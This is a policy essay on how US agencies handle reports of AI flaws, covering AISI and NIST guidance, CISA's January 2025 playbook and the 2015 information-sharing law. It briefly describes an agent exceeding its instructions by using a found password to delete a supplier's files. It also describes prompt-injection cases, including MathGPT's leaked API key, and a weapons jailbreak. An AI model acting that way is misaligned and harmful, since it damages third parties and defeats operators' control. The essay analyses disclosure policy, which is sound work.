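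AISI's recommendation that companies promise to protect independent testers responds to a gap that Geiger and Chopra had seen in the executive order, which did not mention such protection. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) welcomed the recommendation but wanted Congress to write a safe harbor into law. A promise gives researchers much less protection than a law would, because it covers only the company that makes it, and AISI could not require companies to make one.

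Many developers apparently didn't take this advice, at least on jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's August 2026 survey found that only two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, had a concrete route for reporting them. Both companies' weapons-related bounties also required secrecy from researchers, whereas AISI had wanted a policy that explained how finders should share flaws with the public as well as the developer.

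### What developers would disclose about failed safeguards

AISI was franker about the weakness of safeguards in its January draft than in July. It called them "often underdeveloped and brittle" and noted that a model trained to refuse harmful requests will often comply if someone rewords the request or adds text to it. But it did not ask developers to publish the wording that gets a model to comply.

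Under the seventh objective, on transparency, AISI recommends that companies regularly publish reports on how they measure and manage misuse risk. In July it said these should include the methods and results of evaluations before release, and in January it added evaluations after release. It advises developers to give as much detail as they can without endangering the public, and to describe their safeguards without revealing enough to make them ineffective. A company could report that a red team had defeated its safeguards, withhold the technique, and still be following this advice.

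AISI also changed what it wanted recorded about each red-team exercise. In July, the records were to include results for different levels of access to the model and a summary of the strategies the testers had tried. By January, AISI wanted a "high-level summary" of results, including how far the team succeeded and what the testers thought of the outcome, and no longer listed the strategies. Leaving them out may make the record safer to share, since a list of successful strategies is close to a set of instructions, but it also makes the record less useful to another developer who wants to know whether its own model has the same weakness.

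The January draft adds that a developer can use these records internally or share them outside the company. The developer might share the most sensitive details only with "appropriate national security authorities". This is the closest the guidelines come to describing a report to the federal government about a particular flaw. AISI didn't explain which authorities it meant, how a company should contact them or what they would do with the information.

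AISI gave clearer advice on misuse that had already happened. The January draft advised developers to decide which events to report, compile verified reports in a standard format and share them with third parties such as incident databases and other model developers. A warning about one company's model could then reach its competitors directly, which neither the order's reporting duty nor Biden's later national security memorandum had provided for. But this advice covered only incidents, so a developer that discovered a dangerous jailbreak before any criminal did would have to rely on AISI's more general advice about sharing threat information across the industry.

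In September 2024, the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, responded to the first draft with *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, which asked for an incident reporting mechanism to track misuse after a model's release. Under the January 2025 version, developers would report what they have verified to one another and to private databases. A shared format would make the reports easier to compare, but no one is assigned to collect them all.

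AISI also said that members of the public could report misuse they observe to law enforcement, incident databases or companies in the AI supply chain, and that users who find a model flaw could report it to those companies. Misuse may involve a crime for law enforcement to investigate, but AISI named no government body to receive reports of flaws. In a separate passage, AISI gave government agencies tasks such as studying misuse in classified settings, enforcing the law and helping to spread information about risks, but did not mention taking reports of flaws from the public.

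### The two security documents

SP 800-218A, which NIST completed in July 2024, comes closest to ordinary software practice. It adds advice on generative AI to the Secure Software Development Framework, NIST's recommended practices for companies that make software, and extends the framework's practices for responding to vulnerabilities to AI models. It recommends that developers include model vulnerabilities in their disclosure and repair policies, tell users how to report problems, and follow public databases for news of flaws that might affect them.

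Reports thus go from users and researchers to the developer, through the same process that handles bugs in the rest of its software. Flaw A fits this process easily. Flaw B fits if the company treats a failure of refusal training as a vulnerability. The January draft on misuse avoided that question by using a broader term. Flaw C would be an unusual report for a process designed around software security. Flaw D could fit if someone traced the deleted files to excessive permissions in the software around the model.

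AI 100-2 is NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI systems and contains no reporting scheme. NIST published it in January 2024 and revised it in March 2025. It classifies attacks partly by the attacker's goal. Three of the goals correspond closely to traditional security concerns: stopping a system from working, corrupting what it does, and extracting private information. For generative AI, NIST added a fourth, which it called "abuse" in the 2024 edition and "misuse" in the 2025 edition. In the 2025 edition, this means getting around the owner's restrictions on the system's use, such as those meant to prevent harmful output.

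NIST classified jailbreaks under that fourth objective, so it treated flaw B as an attack on an AI system without claiming that it breached confidentiality, integrity or availability. Flaw A appears in the taxonomy as indirect prompt injection. The taxonomy does not cover flaws C and D because they are not attacks. Nobody in either case is trying to make the system misbehave.

A common vocabulary can still make a report more likely to reach the right team, for example when the researcher and developer agree on how a jailbreak differs from prompt injection. But NIST's taxonomy describes attacks and doesn't cover which reports to accept, so a company can adopt all its terms and keep rejecting reports of jailbreaks.

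### Advice to companies without a federal inbox

Suppose a user finds flaw B in a chatbot whose developer has no disclosure policy for jailbreaks. The draft on misuse recommends that the developer adopt one, but neither the user nor NIST can force it to. The user may send the report to a private incident database, but its operators may want evidence of actual harm and can't order a fix. The four documents don't provide a form for reporting the flaw to a federal agency, and the NIST email address in the January draft is for comments on the draft. The documents also don't give any agency the job of checking the report, finding out which other models have the same flaw and warning their developers.

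A federal agency could have run a voluntary service for reporting harmful model behavior even without regulatory power, which NIST lacks. CERT/CC can't order companies to fix software either, but it receives voluntary reports and contacts the vendors. A similar service for AI would have needed staff to judge reports, rules on confidentiality, contacts at the main developers and a way to decide whether a pattern of bad answers was real, none of which guidance to companies provides.

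*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) gives a fuller list of the choices involved in a reporting system, based on a literature review. The seven choices are the policy goal, who sends and receives reports, which incidents count, how close to actual harm an event must come, whether reporting is enforced, whether reporters can be anonymous, and what happens after a report is made. Its case studies cover nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries, including some run by agencies that do not regulate.

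Measured against that list, NIST had done a fair amount of the groundwork by January 2025. It had defined incidents broadly, set out some minimum contents for a report, advised recording near misses, and defined model flaws to include both jailbreaks and security vulnerabilities. It had left companies to decide who should receive reports, and to make most decisions about anonymity and how to handle reports. A later federal channel could have used much of this material. Until there was one, NIST's broad definitions mattered only as far as developers and private databases applied them.

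### After the change of administration

The guidance remained after Trump revoked Biden's order. AISI had based its January draft on the order, Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 and the National AI Initiative Act, a law that the revocation did not affect. NIST (2025) had invited comments on the draft until March 15, 2025, and kept that deadline when it updated its notice on February 4, so nearly eight weeks of the comment period fell under the new administration. But the guidelines were still only a proposal, which gave developers even less reason to follow them than a final version would have.

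Some of the draft's softer language also predates Trump's second term. In July 2024, AISI told developers to define the levels of misuse risk they considered unacceptable and to release a model only if they had managed the risk adequately. The January 2025 revision, issued under Biden, was less strict about releases. It asked developers to match safeguards to a model's capabilities and choose an "appropriate" deployment strategy, with modification or delay among the options. It also opened reporting to the public and introduced the broader term for flaws.

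NIST published the revised taxonomy two months into Trump's term. The agency still listed misuse as an objective of attackers and counted jailbreaks as attacks, so the change of administration did not immediately narrow its definition of an attack to break-ins and data theft.

In April 2026 NIST also still listed the Generative AI Profile (Autio, Schwartz and colleagues, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*). Its abstract described it as a response to Biden's order, which Trump had revoked about fifteen months earlier. By then the Trump administration had directed NIST, in the AI Action Plan, to revise the parent framework. The listing shows that NIST kept the document available, but it is weaker evidence of whether anyone at the agency was still promoting its advice on incidents.

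## CISA's AI work and the January 2025 collaboration playbook

NIST's guidance covered many kinds of AI flaw but did not provide a federal office to report them to. CISA, by contrast, already took reports of software vulnerabilities and cyber incidents, and from 2023 it worked on handling AI through the same channels. On January 14, 2025, six days before Trump took office, it published a playbook inviting companies to send it information about attacks on AI systems and security vulnerabilities in them. The playbook's scope excluded AI safety, fairness and ethics, so few reports of harmful model behavior would fit within it.

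### AI as a type of software

In 2023 CISA was promoting "secure by design", the principle that manufacturers should build security into their products rather than leave customers to add it. That August, Lai and Spring applied the principle to AI on the agency's behalf in *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*. They called AI "a type of software system" and wanted developers to manage its vulnerabilities and incidents with the practices they already used for other software. For instance, they said that AI engineers should adopt identifiers such as CVE numbers and that programs that open model files should guard against running untrusted code.

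Lai and Spring did accept that some problems were specific to AI. An adversarial input, one crafted to make a model misclassify what it receives, can hide an object from a security camera or make a car misbehave on a road course. They considered the problem similar in concept to ordinary failures to check input, but different in practice. But an attacker can also change a model's output by breaking into the server it runs on, so they thought AI-specific weaknesses mattered mainly once the rest of the system was secure.

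That reasoning applies to flaws that an attacker exploits, but not to a model on a secure server that gives a harmful answer to an ordinary question. Lai and Spring mentioned the debate over safe and fair AI only to say that AI software needed secure design regardless of the debate's outcome.

In October 2023 CISA and its partners extended their guidance on secure design to manufacturers of AI systems and models. In late November CISA and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre issued guidelines for secure AI development, which 23 cybersecurity organizations endorsed. The agency's AI roadmap, published between the two, is the most directly relevant to reporting AI flaws.

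In the roadmap, CISA (2023) planned to show how AI vulnerabilities "fit into the existing coordinated vulnerability disclosure process". It planned to put one AI vulnerability through that process as an operational test, and to get appropriate AI vulnerabilities into NIST's National Vulnerability Database. It would also create a group called JCDC.AI to work on threats to AI systems and vulnerabilities in them. The group would be part of the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), CISA's partnership with companies and other governments. CISA did not report a result of the test in its November 2024 post on red-teaming or in the playbook's launch announcement.

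CISA knew that AI researchers and security professionals used the same words differently. Its AI roadmap gives two definitions of "assurance". The AI definition requires a system to be ethical, unbiased and fair to its users, while the security definition concerns confidence that a system enforces its security policy. CISA wrote that it meant both whenever it used the word alone. It also copied the executive order's definition of AI red-teaming, which covers harmful and discriminatory outputs, but added that the purpose of red-teaming was to find vulnerabilities and manage a system's security.

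CISA had adopted the broader vocabulary, but nearly all the work it planned under the heading "Assure AI systems" concerned security and resilience: risks to critical infrastructure, inventories of software components, vulnerability management and secure design. The roadmap's one objective on bias concerned CISA's own use of AI.

### Safety as part of software testing

A year later, CISA officials Spring and Bawa argued in *AI Red Teaming* that safety testing also belonged with ordinary software practice. They defined AI red-teaming as third-party evaluation of both the safety and the security of AI systems. They classed it as part of software testing, evaluation, verification and validation, which is more than forty years old, and advised AI evaluators not to reinvent that discipline.

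They addressed three supposed differences between AI and other software. They answered the claim that AI is unusual in posing safety risks by citing the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose software flaws led to several deaths in 1986. They also rejected the claim that only AI needs testing for validity and reliability, since automatic brakes have to cope with slick roads and unexpected pedestrians.

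The third claim was that AI is unpredictable, so testers need many trials to find a fault. Spring and Bawa answered that ordinary software can also behave very differently after a tiny change in input. The Therac-25 had a race condition, an error in which operations run in the wrong order. These errors are often hard to reproduce.

Baksh (2024), in *CISA urges use of traditional software evaluation framework for ‘red-teaming’ AI*, dates the post to November 26 and says it covers both safety and security. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) also treats red-teaming as a way to find both security vulnerabilities and safety harms, but extends it to an organization's governance and the assumptions behind a design. Software testing would cover only part of that. It can establish how often a chatbot recommends a harmful dose, but not whether a hospital should be using the chatbot at all.

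Although CISA held that safety belonged in software testing, Spring and Bawa described a limited role for the agency that left most of the safety work to others. CISA would concentrate on red-teaming that "primarily" supported security evaluations. It had joined a government task force, led by AISI, on testing AI for national security risks, and would contribute cybersecurity expertise. Partners had also begun asking it for penetration tests of large language models.

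### The 2024 tabletop exercises

The playbook grew out of two tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an imagined emergency. The first was on June 13, 2024, at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia. According to CISA, more than 50 AI experts spent four hours on a simulated cybersecurity incident involving an AI-enabled system. CyberScoop's *CISA leads first tabletop exercise for AI cybersecurity* reported that 15 companies took part and that cyber agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand observed.

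CISA named 13 of the companies, including OpenAI, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Amazon Web Services and several firms that sell security for AI systems, such as HiddenLayer and Protect AI. The FBI, the National Security Agency and the Defense and Justice departments also took part. CISA's list includes no university or civil society group. The participants suited an exercise about hacking, but few would have been specialists in discrimination or medical harm.

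One purpose was to agree on terms. Clayton Romans, associate director of JCDC, told CyberScoop that an incident could mean a threat to an AI system or to another system that an AI had created. He wanted a shared vocabulary for companies new to the field and those that had worked with JCDC for years. Participants told Axios (*Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation*, 2024) that an attack on an AI-enabled system would call for a different playbook from a typical hack. Their view is in slight tension with CISA's insistence that AI is software, though familiar methods could work for testing a system even if responding to an attack on it requires new ones.

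The playbook's narrow scope dates from at least June 2024, well before the presidential election, so it was not a concession to the incoming administration. Inside Cybersecurity's *CISA, industry partners conduct artificial intelligence tabletop exercise to inform upcoming playbook* (2024) quotes exercise material that limited AI incidents to those jeopardizing confidentiality, integrity or availability. CISA used almost the same words in the playbook seven months later.

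The second exercise took place in September at the San Francisco headquarters of Scale AI, which supplies data for training models. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Launches Playbook to Boost AI Cybersecurity Collaboration* reports that the exercise focused on cybersecurity in financial services. The participants, who this time included companies that used AI in their own operations, tested a draft of the playbook. CISA said about 150 specialists attended the two exercises in total.

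CISA wrote in its *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* that it had wanted information "beyond conventional cybersecurity incidents". The agency more likely meant the unfamiliar details of an attack on a model than harmful model behavior without an attacker, because the objectives listed below that phrase concern cyber incidents involving AI-enabled systems and a "multistage AI incident".

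In *Thoughts*, a set of notes on the exercise, Lucas praised the exercise but found "information sharing" too broad a problem to solve. He wanted CISA to work out what information each party lacked, because that would show what might persuade companies to take part. A bank that uses a chatbot may want to know which prompts attackers are sending to other banks, while the chatbot's developer may want to know what happened after its product was installed. The playbook answers part of this criticism with long lists of useful details, but it is less specific about what a company gets in return.

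### The definition and the disclaimer

Under the playbook's working definition, an AI cybersecurity incident is an occurrence that, without lawful authority, jeopardizes or is about to jeopardize the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, another system that the AI system enables or created, or information stored on any of them. The definition doesn't explicitly mention an attacker, but "without lawful authority" implies one in most cases, since it suggests that someone did something they had no right to do.

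The playbook's disclaimer excludes AI fairness and ethics, as well as AI safety, including dangers to people's lives or health, property and the environment. CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook Fact Sheet* (2025) repeats this disclaimer. The agency told organizations to address safety dangers promptly under their own applicable procedures.

Spring and Bawa had listed those same four risks seven weeks earlier in their definition of safety, which they took from NIST. In November, then, CISA described safety and security as two parts of one testing discipline, and in January it set up a reporting arrangement for security alone. These positions are compatible if an agency may test for more kinds of flaws than it accepts reports about. But someone who tested a model as Spring and Bawa recommended would find both safety and security flaws, and under the playbook could send CISA only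 the security flaws.

The disclaimer also offered a weaker alternative to the channel than it might seem. Users of general-purpose chatbots often lack the safety procedures and regulators that a hospital or an airline can turn to, and NIST had acknowledged only six months earlier that no formal channels existed for reporting AI incidents.

One can read the exclusion less strictly. Cyberattacks often endanger life or property, and CISA exists partly to protect hospitals, water plants and power grids from them, so it can hardly have meant to turn away a report of a hacked AI system in a water plant just because people might get hurt. CISA probably wanted reports of security incidents whatever their consequences, but not reports of dangers that didn't involve security. The disclaimer doesn't say this explicitly, so a cautious company lawyer could read it either way.

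### What to send, and where

The playbook is voluntary and addresses companies that provide, develop or adopt AI. CISA wrote it mainly for JCDC's partners but invited others to use it. It distinguishes routine sharing from reports about a particular incident or vulnerability. Routine sharing covers observed malicious activity, trends, assessments and pre-release publications, so that CISA and its partners can follow what attackers are doing.

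To report an incident, a JCDC partner can email the collaborative, or fill in CISA's encrypted web form for voluntary incident reports and then notify a JCDC representative by email. Organizations outside JCDC can also email the collaborative. Reports of newly discovered vulnerabilities go through the "Report a Vulnerability" link on CISA's coordinated disclosure page.

CISA said a proof of concept (a demonstration that an exploit works) should go through the second route if it isn't public, because it is sensitive. If it is already in the news or on social media, the reporter can include it in an ordinary email to JCDC. The same flaw can therefore take either route, depending on whether a researcher finds it first and discloses it privately or criminals exploit it first and the victim reports an incident.

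The playbook contains two checklists, and CISA reprinted the one for incidents and vulnerabilities as a tear sheet. Much of it would look familiar to any security team. It asks how the attacker got in, which internet addresses were involved, whether the attacker moved to other systems, what information was lost and how confident the reporter is. Other items are specific to AI:

- the model's name, version, architecture, source and task, with anything known about its training data and developer;
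- any agents, "copilot" assistants or third-party platforms in use;
- outside systems to which the model may have had direct access;
- the adversarial prompt, along with the part of the model's response that shows the attack worked;
- the type of attack, with reference if possible to ATLAS, a public catalog of attacks on AI systems maintained by the nonprofit MITRE.

The request for a prompt and response is the most useful of these to anyone interested in jailbreaks, because it gives CISA what another developer would need to test its own model. NIST's minimum contents for an incident report had no separate field for prompts or responses, and AISI's January draft on misuse asked developers to record only a high-level summary of red-team results. CISA asked for more revealing material than NIST or AISI did, but only as evidence of an attack.

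CISA also said it welcomed reports that didn't meet every point on the checklist. That was probably wise, because people using somebody else's model rarely know its architecture or training data. The agency encouraged partners to share "early and often", since the causes of an AI security problem can be hard to identify.

When a report arrives, CISA sorts it by urgency and analyzes it. The agency checks the information, combines it with other reports, removes identifying details and adds context from elsewhere. It may ask the reporter or other partners questions, and it may publish a warning. Senders use the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels, to tell recipients how widely they may share information. Within those limits, CISA can share it with industry, federal and state agencies and foreign governments.

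In more serious cases CISA can notify victims, share methods for detecting the attack, offer its services or coordinate action against the attackers' infrastructure. This was an improvement on Biden's reporting duty for AI developers, which did not task Commerce with warning anyone. Under the playbook, competitors could learn about a prompt that had defeated one company's system. But CISA did not promise anyone who filed a report that it would take these actions, and it set itself no deadlines.

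### MathGPT and the four example flaws

CISA's worked example in the playbook is MathGPT, a public web application that answered math questions. A language model turned each question into a short program, which the application ran to get the answer. An outsider used prompt injection to make the model write programs of his choosing. These programs exposed settings on the host machine, including the application's secret key for OpenAI's GPT-3, and could also make the application stop responding. The developers then filtered certain prompts and replaced the key.

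The case fits the playbook's definition well, because the theft of the key breached confidentiality and the stall made the application unavailable. It also shows why security reports should include prompts, since the attacker got in through prompts alone. But the harm came from the code that the application ran. If the same prompts had only made the model display dangerous text, there would have been no stolen key or outage to report.

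Flaw A, the email assistant that runs an attacker's code, is the same kind of flaw as the one in MathGPT. A researcher who found it before any attack would report it as a vulnerability, and a company that was attacked through it would report an incident. The checklist would cover the malicious email, the assistant's permissions and any other systems the assistant could reach.

Flaw B, the jailbreak that yields weapons instructions, is mostly outside the playbook's scope because it breaches none of the three security properties and the danger is to human life. NIST staff later sorted a similar example the same way. At a workshop in May 2026, Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, adopted the playbook's definition for attacks on AI and listed prompt injection as one such attack. They put the use of a model to help make a bioweapon in a separate category for harm from AI misuse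 or malfunction.

CISA could still receive a jailbreak in a report about something else. If a thief jailbreaks a bank's chatbot to steal customers' records, the bank has a confidentiality breach and should include the prompt in its report. The same prompt might work just as well for getting weapons instructions from another company's model. CISA would then have a dangerous jailbreak because of the stolen records, and would have received nothing from a researcher who found the same prompt but tried it only on weapons. That researcher could email JCDC under the playbook, but CISA would have no stated reason to act on the message.

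Flaw C is the easiest to classify. It involves no security breach, and the disclaimer covers both the discriminatory answer, which is a fairness issue, and the harmful dose of medicine, which is a health risk.

Flaw D is harder to classify. The agent that found a password and deleted a supplier's files damaged integrity and availability, arguably without lawful authority, since nobody had allowed it to use the password. But the server was neither part of the AI system nor enabled or created by it, so the loss falls just outside the definition. The supplier could still report the deletion to CISA as an ordinary cyber incident. If the supplier knew that an agent was responsible, the checklist's items on agents and connected systems would help CISA trace the cause. Raunak and Cihon distinguish incidents in which AI is the "object" from those in which it is the "subject", and flaw D falls in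 the second group, with misuse and malfunction.

### One channel or two

Several researchers think reporting of AI flaws shouldn't be limited to security flaws. Cattell and Ghosh, with Lucie-Aimée Kaffee, set out their alternative in full in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024). In March 2025, two months after the playbook, Longpre and colleagues argued in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* for standard reports of AI flaws, broad disclosure programs run by developers with legal protection for researchers, and better ways to pass reports to everyone affected. They considered this urgent partly because a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others.

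Some evidence also suggests that most AI incidents don't involve an attacker. Brennen (2026), of the technology investor In-Q-Tel, presented an analysis of 169 AI incidents from 1988 to 2021, of which 95% were unintentional. A reporting channel limited to attacks would have missed nearly all of them. The incidents came from media reports, which may undercount attacks because companies often keep them quiet, while victims of a discriminatory or malfunctioning system may talk to reporters. The sample also ends before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so it provides little information about jailbreaks. Even so, attacks would have to be very heavily underreported to make up most of the total.

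One practical argument for keeping security separate is the work of sorting reports. Cattell and Ghosh noted that reports of bias take repeated trials to confirm. Millions of people get bad answers from chatbots, and if even a small share of them wrote to CISA, urgent reports of attacks could get lost among the complaints.

Spring and Bawa's post weakens this argument somewhat. If ordinary software is also unpredictable, and security teams have long dealt with errors that are hard to reproduce, the need for repeated trials doesn't by itself justify rejecting a report. The volume of complaints is a better reason to reject one, though a channel can manage volume by requiring evidence. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee's design includes automated verification and an independent panel to judge disputed reports. Longpre and colleagues wanted standard reports partly to make sorting easier, and neither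 proposal calls for accepting every complaint about a bad answer.

Another ground is whether a flaw can be fixed. NVIDIA's objection to CVE numbers for models applies here too, since there may be no specific fix for biased career advice or a general susceptibility to jailbreaks. The objection is weaker for a channel like JCDC, which is also meant to warn people. A hospital that learns a chatbot gets doses wrong can stop using it whether or not the developer has a fix, and CISA's own checklist allows for flaws that a company has decided to accept.

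The law provides a stronger reason for the playbook's narrow scope. The playbook relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects only the sharing of cyber threat indicators and defensive measures, so a company reporting discriminatory output might get no protection. CISA couldn't have extended the law's protection by writing a broader playbook. The gap matters because companies are already wary of sharing information. According to a CyberScoop opinion piece on the playbook, many companies were reluctant to share details with federal agencies after the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, a fuel pipeline operator, because they feared regulatory consequences or exposure of their data. A company admitting that its product endangers people has at least as much to fear.

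These points justify separate teams, different standards of evidence and probably different legal terms. They are a much weaker justification for having no federal channel for flaws outside CISA's scope. CISA could have passed those reports to AISI, then the government's main contact with AI developers, but the fact sheet only directs organizations to their own procedures. A single form that sent reports to several recipients would have had much of the benefit of one channel without making security analysts judge medical advice, and the FLARE-AI website works roughly this way.

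Raunak and Cihon also separated the two in their plans for guidance on incident response. One workstream would update cybersecurity practice for attacks on AI, and the other would cover misuse and malfunction, especially when they threaten national security or public safety. The guidance would therefore cover flaw B and might cover flaw D, but it would probably still leave out biased career advice. It would address how organizations should respond to incidents, but would not create an office to take reports.

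### Use of the playbook after January 2025

CISA's director, Jen Easterly, promised at the launch that the agency would update the playbook regularly, and the announcement called it a "living document". CISA does not appear to have released a revised edition. It also does not seem to have published how many reports it received under the playbook, what they were about or whether any led to a warning, so it is impossible to tell whether companies followed the checklist.

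CISA published statements praising the playbook from Cisco, HiddenLayer, Palo Alto Networks, Protect AI and Stability AI. Cisco's *Advancing AI Security and Contributing to CISA's JCDC AI Efforts* credited the second exercise with making the playbook practical. All five companies had helped write the playbook and most sell security products, so their praise is better evidence of goodwill than of the playbook's use.

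The best evidence that anyone kept using the playbook is the May 2026 workshop, where NIST staff borrowed its definition sixteen months after publication and under a different president. The playbook had less influence on at least one large law firm, Mayer Brown, which told clients in February 2026 that no authoritative government body had defined an AI incident. NIST's Generative AI Profile did contain a broad definition, though CISA had defined only AI cybersecurity incidents. A company that relied on Mayer Brown's advice would have had little idea that either agency had tried to settle what it should report.

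## Legal protection for sharing and research, and bills to widen reporting

CISA's playbook relied on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 to protect companies that sent in reports. That law covers only security information, and it lapsed twice within thirteen months of the playbook's release. Outside researchers who look for other kinds of harm asked for an exemption from copyright law in 2024 and didn't get one. Several bills in Congress would have expanded reporting to include unsafe AI behavior as well as security flaws.

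### What the 2015 Information Sharing Act protects

The Act has the same initials as the agency CISA, and many headlines call it "CISA 2015". It removes some of the legal risks of reporting but doesn't require anyone to report. Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025), a law firm's summary, lists the main protections. Companies can exchange cybersecurity information with one another without antitrust liability, which matters to AI developers because the companies they would most usefully warn are their competitors. They are also protected from liability for monitoring their own systems. Whatever they share is exempt from public-records laws and keeps any trade-secret or privileged status.

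Federal agencies may use the information only for cybersecurity purposes, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through September 2026* also mentions safeguards on regulatory use. A company that discloses a weakness therefore has some assurance that a regulator won't use the disclosure against it.

These protections apply to two kinds of information, "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures". The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024) explain both through a chain of further terms:

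- A cyber threat indicator is information needed to describe or identify any of several things. They include a security vulnerability, a method of exploiting one or of defeating a security control, a trick that makes a legitimate user unwittingly help an attacker, and the harm that an incident causes.
- A defensive measure is anything applied to an information system to detect, prevent or reduce a known or suspected threat or vulnerability. It can't be something that breaks into or seriously harms another party's system without consent.
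- A security vulnerability is any attribute of hardware, software, a process or a procedure that could help someone defeat a security control.
- A security control is a safeguard against unauthorized efforts to harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system or its information.
- A cybersecurity threat is an action on or through an information system that may result in an unauthorized effort to harm the system's security or any of those three properties. Speech that the First Amendment protects doesn't count, and neither does an action that "solely involves a violation of a consumer term of service".

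The definition of a vulnerability covers "any attribute" of software, but only if the attribute helps defeat a security control. Security controls protect the same three properties that limit most other federal definitions, so a tendency to give bad advice would not qualify on its own.

### Whether a jailbreak counts

A person who jailbreaks a chatbot at home has usually broken the developer's consumer terms of service, and an action that "solely" violates those terms is not a cybersecurity threat. This exclusion doesn't cover a user who also steals other customers' records, and it may not cover a business that has a negotiated contract rather than consumer terms. Even when the exclusion doesn't apply, an action has to threaten the security of a system or its information to count as a cybersecurity threat, and getting weapons instructions from a chatbot generally doesn't.

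However, a company can share a cyber threat indicator without identifying a threat. An indicator may describe only a security vulnerability or a method of defeating a security control, and neither of those definitions includes the exclusion for consumer terms. A developer could therefore argue, as under NIST's definition of a vulnerability, that refusal training is a control and that a jailbreak defeats it.

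The strength of that argument depends on what the training protects. Training that stops a model from revealing a customer's files protects confidentiality. Training that stops it from writing malicious code arguably protects information systems, because the statute refers to "an information system" and not only to the developer's own. Training that stops it from explaining how to make a nerve agent protects people rather than information or information systems. The Act may therefore cover a jailbreak for cyberattacks but probably doesn't cover flaw B, the jailbreak that yields weapons instructions, although a court could read the words differently.

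This line is awkward because one prompt may get around the controls on both malicious code and weapons. A developer that found such a prompt could describe it to a rival as a way around the controls on malicious code, and would have a fair claim to protection. The rival could then use the same description to fix its safeguards on weapons.

### The other example flaws

Flaw A, the email assistant that runs an attacker's code, easily fits the Act's terms. The hidden instructions are a method of exploiting a vulnerability, and a filter that catches them is a defensive measure. The assistant's owner may also count as a legitimate user who unwittingly helps an attacker.

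The Act almost certainly doesn't cover Flaw C, the discriminatory or dangerous answer to an ordinary question, because nobody has defeated a security control. The Act doesn't forbid other kinds of sharing, so a hospital that discovers a chatbot is recommending harmful doses can still warn other hospitals or a federal agency, but without the Act's protections.

Flaw D, in which an agent deletes a supplier's files, fits the Act better than it fits the playbook, because the Act covers information systems generally. If the agent had no lawful authority to use the password it found, the deletion is an incident, and the supplier can share details of the harm. The exposed password is probably a vulnerability.

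The agent's tendency to exceed its instructions may also be a vulnerability, but this is less certain. The tendency is an attribute of software and helped to defeat a login, but the definition of a security control refers to an "unauthorized effort", which may imply someone who means to cause damage. The agent's operator would want an answer before telling CISA what happened. Either way, the Act protects the sharing of information and would not shield the operator from a claim for the lost files.

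Federal agencies can also share qualifying reports outside the government. Another part of the U.S. Code requires the heads of national intelligence, homeland security, defense and justice to issue procedures for sharing indicators with companies, and with the public where appropriate. These procedures should use existing ISACs as far as practicable.

### Two lapses and three extensions

Congress wrote the Act to last ten years, and it expired on September 30, 2025. A government shutdown began that night, before lawmakers had agreed on a replacement. The funding law of November 12 revived the Act, but only through January 30, 2026.

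The Act then lapsed again for a few days. On February 3, President Trump signed an extension through September 30, 2026, and Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) describes the extension as retroactive to the original expiration date. MeriTalk's *Senate Passes Stopgap Funding Bill Extending Key Tech Programs* reported that the Senate voted 90–6 in August for a stopgap funding bill with a third extension. In September the House passed the bill, which moved the expiration date to December 11, 2026.

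The first lapse appears to have had little effect on actual sharing, according to Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September*. Companies may have expected Congress to restore the law, as it soon did. But repeated short extensions make it hard to plan a new reporting program around the Act. In July 2026, industry groups told House leaders that another lapse would endanger Gold Eagle, the Treasury Department's new clearinghouse for vulnerabilities.

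The main obstacle to a longer renewal was a concern about free speech, not AI. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) identifies Senator Rand Paul, the Republican chairman of the Senate homeland security committee, as a roadblock to otherwise bipartisan efforts. He wanted any renewal to address that concern.

The House put a ten-year extension of the Act in its version of the annual defense bill. According to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*, the provision would also add a definition of AI, update the procedures for sharing and address the use of AI for cybersecurity. These changes mostly concern AI as a tool for attack and defense, and none would obviously make biased career advice a cyber threat indicator. On November 1, 35 business associations asked congressional leaders to keep the provision,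 but the Senate had not yet begun debating its own defense bill. Unless Congress acted, the Act was due to expire on December 11.

The extensions of November 2025 and February 2026 did not change the Act's substance. Under it, companies could safely share the same information after the change of administration as before, except during the gaps between extensions.

### The 2024 request for a copyright exemption

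Researchers who test AI systems face different legal risks. Section 1201 of the copyright code, part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, generally forbids people to get around technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. Good-faith security research already had an exemption.

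For the 2024 round, Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption to study bias in generative AI models. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) notes that his proposal would also have covered sharing the findings and methods. Supporters then widened the request to "trustworthiness" research, which included research into discrimination, copyright infringement and other harmful outputs. One supporter was the Hacking Policy Council. Harley Geiger, who had earlier criticized the executive order for not addressing independent research, spoke for the council at a hearing in April.

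In their *Ex Parte Letter* (2024), the Hacking Policy Council and a group of academics argued that this research had less legal protection than security research. They cited the many signatories of an earlier letter as evidence that the gap was likely to discourage researchers. Two organizations that license copy protection for video discs objected that the proposed purposes were effectively unlimited.

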